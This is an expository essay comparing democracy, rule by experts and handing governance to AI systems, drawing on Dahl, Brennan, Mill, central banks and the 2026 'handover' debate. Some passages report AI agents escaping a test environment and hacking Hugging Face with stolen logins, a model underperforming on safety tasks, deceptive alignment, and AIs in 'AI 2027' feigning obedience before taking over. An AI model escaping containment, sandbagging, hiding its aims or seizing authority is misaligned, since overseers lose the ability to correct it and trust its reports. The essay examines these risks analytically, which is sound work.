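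The evidence on war covers many more cases. In 1983 the political scientist Michael Doyle examined wars since 1816 and found that secure liberal states had not fought one another, although they had often fought other kinds of state. Later researchers tested this "democratic peace" statistically by comparing pairs of countries year by year. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa found in 1995 that pairs of democracies were significantly less likely to fight only after 1945, when many of them were allies against the Soviet Union, so the common enemy, rather than democracy, might explain the peace. Kosuke Imai and James Lo replied in 2021 that a hidden cause of this kind would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to account for the pattern.

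That makes the correlation look solid, but it applies only when both countries are democracies. China is not one, so the democratic peace offers little reassurance about a race between the United States and China, the two leading powers in AI.

### Economic growth

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. Countries tend to democratise after an economic slump, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, and the paper uses three methods to address this.

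- They compared countries' incomes over time, allowing for each country's permanent characteristics and the recent path of its economy.
- They estimated how recent economic performance affected the chance of democratising, and weighted countries to make the comparison fairer.
- They used regional waves. When a country's neighbours democratise, it becomes more likely to do so itself, for reasons that may have little to do with its own economic prospects.

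All three gave similar results. Twenty-five years after a country became a democracy, its income per person was about 20 to 25% higher than it would otherwise have been. The gains seemed to come from more investment, economic reform, better schooling and health care, and less unrest, though the evidence on these causes was weaker.

In *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, Eberhardt (2022) reanalysed the same data without assuming that democracy has the same effect everywhere. He used countries that never democratised to estimate worldwide economic trends, and allowed each of 61 other countries to respond to those trends differently. The average long-run gain fell to about 10%. The earlier estimate from regional waves became statistically insignificant when he dropped between 3 and 7% of the observations, whereas his own stayed significant until he had dropped a third or more.

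The long-run figure also depends on how quickly a country's income settles after a change. If it settles slowly, a small yearly boost can build up for decades. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) estimated this speed for 157 countries, in a model that left democracy out. The estimate rose from about 3% a year to 11% when the model let countries have different trends and adjust at different rates. If income settles faster, the same yearly boost from democracy would produce a smaller total gain.

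There may be too few countries to tell whether democracy improves outcomes such as income and peace. Doucette (2024) tested this in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?* by randomly matching one country's income history with another's history of democracy, which removed any real connection between the two. He then added an artificial effect of known size and checked how often the standard method found it. Even with data on about 180 countries from 1800 to 2015, democracy had to make countries around 16% richer for the method to detect the effect 80% of the time. For civil war, it had to cut the risk by 80% to be detected as often. When the true effect is small, statistically significant estimates may be far too large or even in the wrong direction.

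Doucette also ran the analysis in many of the ways other researchers have chosen, and found democracies about 9% richer on average. That is close to Eberhardt's 10%, but Doucette calculates that an effect this size is too small to detect reliably. The best reading of the evidence is that democracy brings a modest economic benefit, and there is little support for the once popular view that it holds growth back.

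### Late feedback and irreversible errors

These studies compare democracies with the colonies, dictatorships and one-party states that actually existed. None of them compares a democracy with a well-run council of AI experts, because no country has had one. Independent agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration operate inside democracies, so their results count as part of democracy's record. That record is therefore a reason to distrust rulers who answer to nobody, including a lab that acquired a government's powers, but not to avoid delegating to specialists.

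Acemoglu and colleagues found that competitive elections, limits on executive power and wider political participation tended to improve together, so their estimates measure the combined effect of these changes, not that of voting alone. Their results are consistent with the view that courts and divided power produce most of the benefit.

Sen's explanation should also apply to AI harms that are sudden, visible and easy to blame on someone. If an automated benefits system wrongly cut off a million pensioners, newspapers would report it within days and ministers would be under strong pressure to fix it. Slower harms, such as officials gradually losing the skill to check a machine's advice, look more like chronic malnutrition, which Indian democracy handled badly.

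The evidence on growth is a poor guide to decisions about the pace of AI, because the benefits of democracy took about 25 years to build up, while METR's time horizons for AI double every few months. But the apparent causes of those benefits are relevant to sharing the gains from AI. Governments that had to win elections seem to have spent more on schools and health care, and they might do the same with revenue from AI, as long as they still depend on a broad public.

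Irreversible mistakes are the hardest case. A famine develops over months, and a government that notices late can still send grain. With an AI system that nobody could switch off, the first clear evidence of danger could be the disaster itself. Neither mathematical result solves this problem. Without feedback on similar decisions, nobody can tell whether voters or experts are right 55% of the time or 45%. In Hong and Page's model, problem-solvers can check whether a point is higher before they move to it, but a society deciding whether to build superintelligence can't check the outcome in advance and might not be able to reverse its decision.

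People who value democracy for its results therefore have a reason to want AI development to proceed in reversible steps. A regulator could, for example, limit a new model to a few hundred hospitals for a year before allowing general release. Doctors, patients and journalists would then have time to find its faults, and legislators could still withdraw it.

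## The case for rule by experts

Doctors and journalists can notice a model's mistakes, but few people have the skills to work out why it makes them or what harm it could do if misused. Even the engineers who build frontier models understand only part of what happens inside them. Supporters of guardianship conclude that the people who understand such systems best should make the decisions about them.

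### From Plato's ship to Brennan's jury

The argument goes back to Plato's *Republic*, from the fourth century BC. Socrates describes a ship whose owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of the sea. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to navigate, and they threaten to cut to pieces anyone who says it can be taught. Whoever persuades or drugs the owner takes command. The sailors call the one man who has studied the stars and winds a useless stargazer.

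In Plato's ship analogy, the owner stands for the people of Athens, and the sailors for the politicians who flatter them. In an AI version, the sailors would include company executives promising cures and victory over China, and the navigator might be a safety researcher whose warnings everyone ignores. Plato objects that elections reward skill at winning support, which has little to do with skill at governing.

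The philosopher Renford Bambrough objected in 1956 that knowing how to navigate a ship is different from knowing where it should go. It is also unclear who the experts on governing advanced AI would be, because nobody has done it before. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, but they have disagreed publicly for years about whether AI could wipe out humanity.

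John Stuart Mill wanted educated people to have extra votes, but not all the power. In *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859), he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he added that poor people should be able to earn extra votes by examination, and that the educated should never have enough votes to pass laws in their own class's interest. Britain already had a limited version of this, and until 1950 graduates of many universities could vote a second time, for separate university seats.

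Mill's scheme would give AI specialists very little influence. Suppose a country with 100 million voters gave six votes each to 100,000 specialists. Their extra votes would make up about 0.5 per cent of the total, enough to decide only a very close referendum. The extra votes would matter more if they went to graduates in general, but a degree in law or French literature does not teach anyone to judge an AI safety test.

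The American philosopher Jason Brennan gives the argument a moral basis in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that a jury that ignores or cannot follow the evidence wrongs the person it convicts, even if that person is guilty, and that an electorate that decides in the same way wrongs everyone subject to the result. He holds that citizens have a right to competent decision-makers, so it is normally unjust to force on them a high-stakes decision made incompetently or in bad faith. He concludes from surveys of voters' knowledge that electorates often fail this test. He would replace democracy with epistocracy, which gives more political power to people with more political knowledge, but only if epistocracy turned out to work better.

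Brennan's principle applies the egalitarian complaint to voters as well. The farmer who has never used a chatbot could object to ignorant voters risking his life, just as he could object to a lab's executives doing so. But the principle doesn't favour the labs either, because a lab that rushed out a model to beat a rival would violate it, however much its engineers knew.

One of Brennan's proposals is a council, open to anyone who passes a hard examination, that could veto laws but not make them. It could block a law that put an untested model in charge of air traffic, but it couldn't stop a lab from building a dangerous model that no law forbade, which is the more pressing problem in the United States. Under another proposal, everyone would vote and also take a factual quiz, and statisticians would estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had known the answers. The quiz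 would be very hard to write for AI because the most important questions, such as whether future models will stay under human control, have no agreed answers. Whoever marked the quiz could therefore end up deciding the vote.

### Dahl on nuclear weapons

Robert Dahl took guardianship, or rule by experts, more seriously than most supporters of democracy do. In a 1953 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy. He returned to the subject in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy Versus Guardianship* (1985) and condensed the argument into a lecture, *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), which he gave in Chile during the military dictatorship. He chose nuclear weapons because they made the best case for guardians, as few subjects were as complicated and none had such enormous consequences.

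Dahl's main reply was that choices about nuclear weapons were moral as well as technical. Drawing on a 1983 letter by the American Catholic bishops, he asked whether a nuclear war could ever be justified, and whether it was right to threaten one to prevent it. He also asked whether the United States should destroy Soviet cities if the Soviet Union destroyed American ones, and to what end, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. He saw no reason to think that the small circle in charge of nuclear policy was especially good at answering such questions, and he suspected that specialising in the subject might dull a person's moral sense.

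The same gap exists in AI. An engineer can measure how often a face-recognition system picks out the wrong person, but that measurement does not determine how many wrongful arrests a police force should accept for each murder it solves.

Dahl also doubted experts' technical judgment outside their own specialities. He proposed that anyone who claimed to have mastered the whole art of government should state their policies in a dozen fields and have experts in each field assess the answers. Even within a speciality, he thought, technical conclusions often rest on untested assumptions about how the world works. For example, American planners fitted missiles with several independently aimed warheads, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, which made arms control harder, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single warheads. As late as 1982,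 the American centre that watched for incoming missiles had no reliable emergency power supply.

Specialists at AI labs can overlook such things too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

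Dahl thought that more knowledge helps least when a decision combines uncertainty with a trade-off. He borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200, while another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the first, but when the same options are described in terms of deaths, most choose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switch as readily as naive ones.

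Dahl then imagined two nuclear strategies. The first would probably prevent war indefinitely, but if it failed, nearly every American would die. The second was considerably more likely to end in war, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. He thought expertise could not settle such a choice. A government faces a similar choice when it decides whether to slow AI down and risk letting a less careful rival get ahead, and it can only guess at the probabilities.

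His remaining doubts were about the guardians' motives and who would choose them. Authoritarian governments around the world had claimed to be the true guardians of the common good, and he concluded from their record that power tended to corrupt, that subordinates distorted the information reaching their rulers, and that nobody had found a satisfactory way to select and train guardians or to remove bad ones. He also quoted Mill against guardianship. Despite his interest in extra votes, Mill believed that people's rights are secure only when they can defend those rights themselves.

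Dahl added that a people learns to govern itself by making mistakes. This argument is weak for nuclear war, since few might survive to learn from it, and equally weak for an AI system that nobody could switch off.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a defender of rule by experts could cite that record. But it may owe a good deal to luck, and in the United States the final decision has belonged to an elected president rather than to experts. Van Buuren notes in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that every president since 1945 has had sole legal authority to start a nuclear war. In practice, presidents depended heavily on their staff. Dahl cited the official who looked after the briefcase of launch codes from Lyndon Johnson's presidency to Jimmy Carter's. The official said that each new president learned about its contents at most once, before taking office,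 and that none could open it.

Dahl's remedy was a better-informed public. Schaefer (1986), in *Dahl, Robert. Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Dahl thought the technology to inform everyone already existed. Van Buuren is less hopeful, and argues in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that no theory of nuclear strategy makes nuclear policy sufficiently compatible with democracy. AI should be easier to open up to the public, because most of its uses are civilian and don't depend on keeping an enemy uncertain. But governments owned nuclear weapons, whereas the frontier AI labs are private. Dahl wondered how citizens could recapture "a control that in fact we have never had", and this describes the public's position towards the labs even better.

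### Estlund's two objections

David Estlund's first objection applies even if the experts know everything they claim to know. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule, and he calls the contrary assumption the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietitian may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to clear his kitchen shelves. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) finds the same reasoning in the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS. Even if the program predicted reoffending better than judges did, it would have no right to decide who goes to prison.

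Brennan replies that he claims only that incompetent people lose authority, not that experts earn it by knowing more, much as a patient can refuse a drunken surgeon without claiming the right to operate. This avoids the fallacy, but whoever holds the power that voters lose also needs a justification for holding it. Brennan would look for that justification in better results. There is little evidence of better results so far, because no modern democracy has tried epistocracy in the form he proposes. In the nearest American precedent, southern states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting.

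Estlund's second objection is that an educated electorate may have hidden biases that do more harm than its education does good. Educated people differ from everyone else in class, race and many other respects. Statisticians could give more weight to under-represented groups, as Brennan suggests, but they can correct only for differences that someone has measured. Estlund thinks it is enough that a reasonable person could suspect further biases, even without proof that they exist, because political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept. That standard is very demanding. Voters in ordinary elections also tend to be older and richer than non-voters, and they may have hidden biases too.

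AI specialists are a much narrower group than Mill's graduates, so the objection applies more strongly to them. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, complains that safety researchers live and socialise with employees of the companies they are supposed to check, and read the same things. Greenwood thinks this is why they talk about superintelligence killing everyone while most Americans worry about jobs, scams and data centres. The essay is a polemic built on anecdotes, and a fear can be well founded even if it spread among friends. Still, a shared social life could shape what a whole profession takes seriously, and its members would find this hard to notice.

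Greenwood praises the experienced aviation engineers who studied the risks of drones, and would like people like them to work on AI. Someone would therefore have to choose between rival groups of experts before any of them could govern. Dahl thought nobody had solved this problem of selection.

### Central banks and revocable delegation

Dahl accepted that democracies have to delegate many complicated decisions to specialists. He objected to alienating authority, which, unlike delegating it, leaves the people no way to take it back short of revolution. But he warned, in passages quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy*, that citizens who delegate also need to know enough to set the terms. Otherwise, "the external forms of democracy clothe a de facto regime of guardianship".

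Central banks are the best-studied example of delegation to experts. A government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates, which brings growth now and inflation later. Firms and workers who expect this raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the growth. Officials who never face an election can more credibly promise to keep inflation down.

A 1998 Act of Parliament lets the Bank of England set interest rates, while the government sets the inflation target. The Treasury can overrule the Bank in extreme economic circumstances, and Parliament could repeal the Act. The European Central Bank is closer to guardianship, because its independence rests on a treaty that can change only if every member state agrees.

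Rost describes three separate checks on central banks. The banks publish minutes and hold press conferences, their heads must testify to legislators, and politicians choose the heads' successors. If a bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still ask its governor hostile questions, and the governor may lose the job. These checks work because legislators, with help from a few economists of their own, can judge whether the bank is meeting its target.

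Fairly good evidence links central bank independence to lower inflation. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in 1993 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no sign of slower growth or higher unemployment. From 1955 to 1988, prices rose by about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, where the banks were most independent, and by more than 7% in Italy, Spain and New Zealand, where they were among the least independent. Adam Posen replied that a strong financial sector opposed to inflation may produce both low inflation and an independent bank, in which case independence explains less of the difference in inflation.

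In 2008, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and two colleagues studied what happened after countries made their central banks more independent. The reforms lowered inflation most where rulers faced moderate legal and political limits. Rulers who faced few limits could ignore the new law, and countries with strong limits tended to have sensible policies already. So the success of expert rule-makers depended partly on the political system around them.

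Independence has not prevented central banks from making serious mistakes. In 2021 the US Federal Reserve judged that rising inflation would be temporary, and it kept its main interest rate near zero until March 2022. Inflation reached 9.1% that June. Several other independent central banks made much the same error. But anyone could see the error in the monthly inflation figures, and the banks changed course.

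An AI regulator would have no such figure for the risk of a catastrophe. Ten years without one could mean that the regulator was doing well or that the country had been lucky. The central bank model therefore suits the parts of AI policy where outsiders can check the results, such as testing whether a model helps novices to make a pathogen. Deciding how much risk to accept is more like setting an inflation target, which the elected government does in Britain.

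### The dismissals at OpenAI

A regulator of this kind would need experts who can tell it unwelcome things about the labs, and many of the people with the relevant knowledge work for those labs. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently. By the start of October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

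OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but it did not publish the details or connect the dismissals with METR. In a public statement quoted by ABC News, it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed it when she told them she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three say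 Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and deny leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's newest model to the press. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. A lab has legitimate reasons to guard its secrets, some related to safety, and an employer may have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private. But Pettit's idea of domination applies either way, because it concerns the power an employer holds rather than how the employer uses it. Korbak's job was to help outsiders investigate his employer, and the employer could dismiss him without giving the public a specific reason.

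The company also influenced the audit itself. In September, a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week of the agents' activity. METR still published a detailed account despite these limits. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points to a legal safeguard, which requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, and not its shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety. But this duty does not protect the jobs of staff who bring the directors bad news.

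Central bankers have much more protection. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single eight-year term, and only the EU's highest court can remove them early, for serious misconduct or because they can no longer do the job. Legislatures could give AI inspectors similar job security, along with a legal right to see the labs' evidence. Legislatures would also have to pay enough to attract people the labs want to hire, and bar inspectors from going straight to a lab job when they leave.

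## The case for handing decisions to AI systems

Dahl objected to guardianship mostly because human guardians know too little outside their own fields and tend to become corrupt. A superintelligence might know enough, as Rost observes, and it need not have financial or family interests to serve. Some people in AI safety therefore support giving AI systems final authority, rather than using them only as advisers or tools.

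### Scott Alexander's argument

The best-known defence of the idea is *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander's October 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander distinguishes two views that critics tend to confuse, as Parekh explains in *AI* (2026). Successionists want AI to replace humans as the rulers of Earth, even at humans' expense, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Handoverists put human interests first, and think that aligned AIs, which reliably pursue the aims people want them to, might serve those interests best if they were in control. Alexander finds the handoverist view plausible.

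The strongest version of the argument treats a state as a provider of services. People want safe streets, fair courts and stable prices, and on this view elections are worth having because they have delivered these things better than kings and generals did. If machines could write better laws, keeping human legislators would be like keeping a surgeon whose patients die twice as often as a colleague's. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that supporters often cite self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. Refusing to hand over control could even be unethical, because other people would be harmed. If a child died of a disease that an AI-run health service would have prevented, it would have done the child little good that voters chose the health minister.

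In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. These AIs would reflect on philosophical questions and change their values as a result. This is appealing because an AI whose values were permanently fixed to the moral opinions of 1700 might still defend slavery.

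### Five versions, from Kemalist AI to God

Alexander describes five possible arrangements. The first four have names that refer to familiar political forms, which suggest how much power people would keep.

1. **Kemalist AI.** Kemal Atatürk founded Turkey's secular republic, and its army later saw itself as the guardian of his principles. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, then returned power to civilians. An AI in this role would presumably leave elections and ordinary laws to people, and step in only when a government broke certain basic rules.
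2. **President Claude.** An AI such as Anthropic's Claude would run the executive. People could still elect a legislature and staff the courts, and how much power they kept would depend largely on whether those bodies could remove the president.
3. **Parliament of Angels.** Several AIs would make the laws. People might choose which AIs sat in the parliament, but they would no longer write or vote on legislation.
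4. **Night Watchman.** In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud, and does little else. An AI version would leave people to run nearly everything themselves. But it would control the use of force, so they could probably never dismiss it.
5. **God.** People would satisfy themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". They would keep whatever power it chose to leave them.

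According to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), Alexander seems to favour the last of these five arrangements. That choice makes sense if the AI is wiser and kinder than any human institution, because every limit on it would then make the world worse. But if the AI has a hidden flaw, this arrangement leaves no one able to correct it.

According to Teslo, the most concrete account of a handover so far is *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community. Most other accounts lack detail, so it is hard to say what anyone would be agreeing to.

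### Consent and inevitability

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, thinks that even good outcomes of handing decisions to AI leave little room for self-determination, because people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer chose. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a civilisation, or when most of humanity would have consented to living in one.

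She estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them, hold some version of the view. The figures are rough because she based them on conversations and had been in San Francisco for only three weeks. Still, a third of that community would be a large share of the people who advise on how to make AI safe.

Some of them support handover reluctantly. An employee of a big lab told Teslo that handover was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and that it was better than everyone dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the "silent consensus". In a Harvard lecture that he later adapted into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he said that people in the industry shared it because they thought control by AI was inevitable, whether or not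 they thought it was good.

Ball rejects the prediction as well as the attitude. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. This is a fair point about their forecasting, but it is weak evidence about government, because an official can keep her job for years while a model makes more and more of her decisions. Ball also conceded that if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human competitors, many of liberalism's basic principles might have to be abandoned.

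The writer Jack Despain Zhou objects on behalf of people who would never agree to hand decisions to AI systems. "I do not consent," he writes in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026). Zhou thinks perfect alignment is impossible because there is no single human will for an AI to align with. In his view, every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills. An authority that claimed to settle the conflicts among these wills for good would, he argues, create permanent losers, who would be right to resist it.

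Zhou's refusal can't be decisive by itself, just as one dissenting voter can't block a tax. His point about permanent losers is stronger. People who lose an election can organise for the next one, so they have a reason to tolerate the result. Under the fifth arrangement, there might be no next election. The argument has less force against Kemalist AI, which would leave most political conflicts to people, and it applies equally to any human who sought absolute power.

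Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes handover, as its critics do, but thinks they have nothing better to offer, because every alternative he has seen would lead to something worse or soon fall apart. His example is a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, so that aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. The proposal depends on limiting the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce a limit. Mowshowitz concludes that the labs have no plan and offer only pleasant phrases about doing something democratic.

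The one exception Mowshowitz allows is not building superintelligence in the first place. This exception is large because whether to build it is the first of the five decisions, and the one Lazar and Pascal want the public to make before any other. Mowshowitz also says only that he knows of no better plan, and he doesn't show that none exists. His argument gives people a reason to accept handover only if they have already decided to build superintelligence or can't stop others from building it.

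### The dispute among AI companies

On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios published Mills's report on a dispute among leaders of the largest labs over handing decisions to AI. People familiar with discussions inside Anthropic told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

Mills connected this with earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. In February, Amodei had told *The New York Times* that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. An old company slide made public during a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills also reported that Amodei thinks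 people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions than AI would, and that the company says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

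Observers disagree about how much the denial settles. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his previous remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz, who does not defend the labs' plans, finds the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public, and thinks the slide comes closest to an exception.

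Amodei's distinction is consistent with his remark about safety-critical cases, since braking for a pedestrian is a task. The 2024 essay fits the distinction less well, because deciding how to distribute a society's resources is a large part of governing. But he presented that economy as one possibility, which is different from recommending it.

Amodei's rivals had already backed human control. Earlier in November, Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept one. Amodei dismissed such statements as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because all the companies sell models that automate more and more work. All three men lead competing businesses, so their statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do.

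### Whether anyone could verify the AI's aims

Alexander's fifth arrangement begins only after people have established that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo asks how they could ever know. Good behaviour in tests would not prove this, because a model with other aims might behave well until it has real power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Researchers can now identify some individual features inside working models, but Rost notes that this does not explain why a model makes a particular decision.

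The kind of work that governments do is the hardest to check. Software can be tested by running it, but the faults in a pension law may take 40 years to appear. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats such open-ended, hard-to-check tasks as a central difficulty. It recommends deferring to AIs whose capability is close to the minimum needed. Much weaker systems already show signs of trouble. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #194* (2026). If a model can perform below its ability, examiners can't tell from a low score whether it was unable or unwilling to do the work.

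It would be unfair to require perfect verification of an AI's aims, because nobody can verify a prime minister's aims either. Voters can accept that uncertainty because a prime minister needs the support of colleagues, has to obey the courts and eventually leaves office. An AI president would not need to be perfectly trustworthy if it were under the same limits, although a godlike AI with no limits would need to be almost perfectly so.

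Alexander's condition is therefore strict, but some people would accept a weaker one. In the comments on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, an online essay, one reader argued that it could make sense to trust AIs even if there was a serious chance they were scheming against people. That could be right if the alternatives were bad enough, such as when a less careful rival was about to release something worse. But handover would then be a desperate gamble, and the promise of better laws and hospitals would no longer support it.

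Bentham's Bulldog's version has the added difficulty that if an AI's values change as it reflects, a test in 2030 shows only what it valued then. People would have to trust the way it reflects as well as its present opinions, and they would be least able to judge its reasoning when that reasoning differed most from their own.

### Whether good government is only a matter of results

Even if people could verify the AI's aims, they would still need to agree that results are what matter. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers some support to those who favor handing decisions to AI. He thought an authority was legitimate if obeying it helped people do what they already had reason to do. Rost explains that people don't need to understand the authority's reasoning as long as they can assess its record, much as a patient can trust a doctor whose other patients recover. But Raz limited this to cases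 where people can judge the record for themselves, which they might not be able to do with a superintelligence.

Judging results also requires a standard. Suppose an AI government is considering a dam that would supply power to two million homes and flood a valley where 3,000 people live. Even if it forecast every effect correctly, the forecast would not determine how much a 600-year-old village should count against cheaper electricity. The self-driving car is a poor comparison because its passenger still chooses the destination.

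Supporters of handing decisions to AI can reply that it would consult everyone and weigh their wishes more carefully than any parliament does. It might well do so, but on Christiano's theory people must also be able to see that the government has treated them as equals. If they can't understand the AI's reasoning, they have to take its fairness on trust. Arneson would object less, since he judges governments by their results.

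Kolodny objects to people standing above other people, and he thinks only individuals can do so. If an AI that nobody controlled ruled everyone, all citizens would equally lack influence over it, and no executive or minister would be their superior. By Kolodny's standard, such an AI might be less objectionable than one that took orders from a lab's directors. Pettit's theory doesn't support handing decisions to AI in this way, since Rost applies Pettit's idea of domination even to a perfectly benevolent superintelligence.

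Rost tests the idea of a superintelligence with limited authority against six requirements for good institutions and finds structural failures in four. Better design might fix two of them by keeping the AI within its assigned role and helping government withstand shocks. The other two are that citizens could not follow the justification for decisions that bind them, and could not escape domination while the gap in ability between them and the AI was permanent. Rost thinks these need new political theory. A philosopher who cared only about results could dismiss both complaints. Most people probably care about more than results, which is a reason to ask them but doesn't prove the philosopher wrong.

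### Whether people could take the power back

Most of these worries would matter less if the public could end the arrangement. A parliament that can in practice dismiss an AI legislature has only delegated its powers, as it does to a central bank, and Dahl accepted delegation. Weak versions of handover may therefore be compatible with democracy, but this defence does not extend to stronger versions, which involve giving up final authority.

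A legal right to dismiss the AI would not be enough. The AI would also have to be corrigible, meaning that it cooperates with attempts to correct it or switch it off even when it has incentives to resist. Nobody yet knows whether a system capable of resisting can be made reliably corrigible. Rost adds that using the override must not require abilities that the people in charge lack. For example, a minister who can't tell when the AI should be switched off could not use the override well.

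A central bank is subject to several separate checks, but Rost argues that such checks on a superintelligence would fail together, because they all depend on people understanding what it is doing. A legislator who could not follow the superintelligence's explanation would also not know what to ask, or whether a replacement would do better.

Time limits are an obvious safeguard, but they can fail. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it, after the Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist members. The act was due to expire after four years, but by then the Nazis had banned every other party, and a parliament of their own supporters renewed it. An AI government could outlast its time limit without repressing anyone, because after 20 years without human legislators, few people would remember how to draft a budget. A commenter on *Three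 thoughts on civilisational handoff* similarly argues that keeping human institutions is necessary for taking power back but probably not sufficient, because they would atrophy. Regular periods of human rule might help people keep these skills, just as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

### Handover by vote and by drift

A referendum would address part of Teslo's objection about consent. But unlike in an ordinary vote, the majority would be deciding for people who might never get a vote of their own, including everyone not yet born. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be free to give up freedom. A nation that voted for the fifth arrangement would be doing something similar on behalf of its grandchildren. A vote to let an AI run the tax office for five years would not raise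 this problem. Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular with the general public, so a referendum on the stronger versions would probably fail.

Drift is therefore the more likely route. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes two events that could be far apart in time. In a decision handoff, AIs make all the important decisions in practice. In a trust handoff, people lose the ability to stop the AIs from taking over and can only hope they won't. The essay's example is one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025. In that ending, people lose the ability to stop the AIs in about September 2027, but the AIs keep pretending to be obedient and take over openly only later, so anyone waiting for a formal transfer of power would notice too late.

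Decisions might pass to AI systems without a formal transfer. One commenter on the essay imagines a president who makes every decision himself but bases them all on an AI's briefings, and calls this a decision handoff in disguise. Leaders are usually too fond of power to give it away, so probably few will vote to make an AI president, but they may still follow an adviser that is nearly always right.

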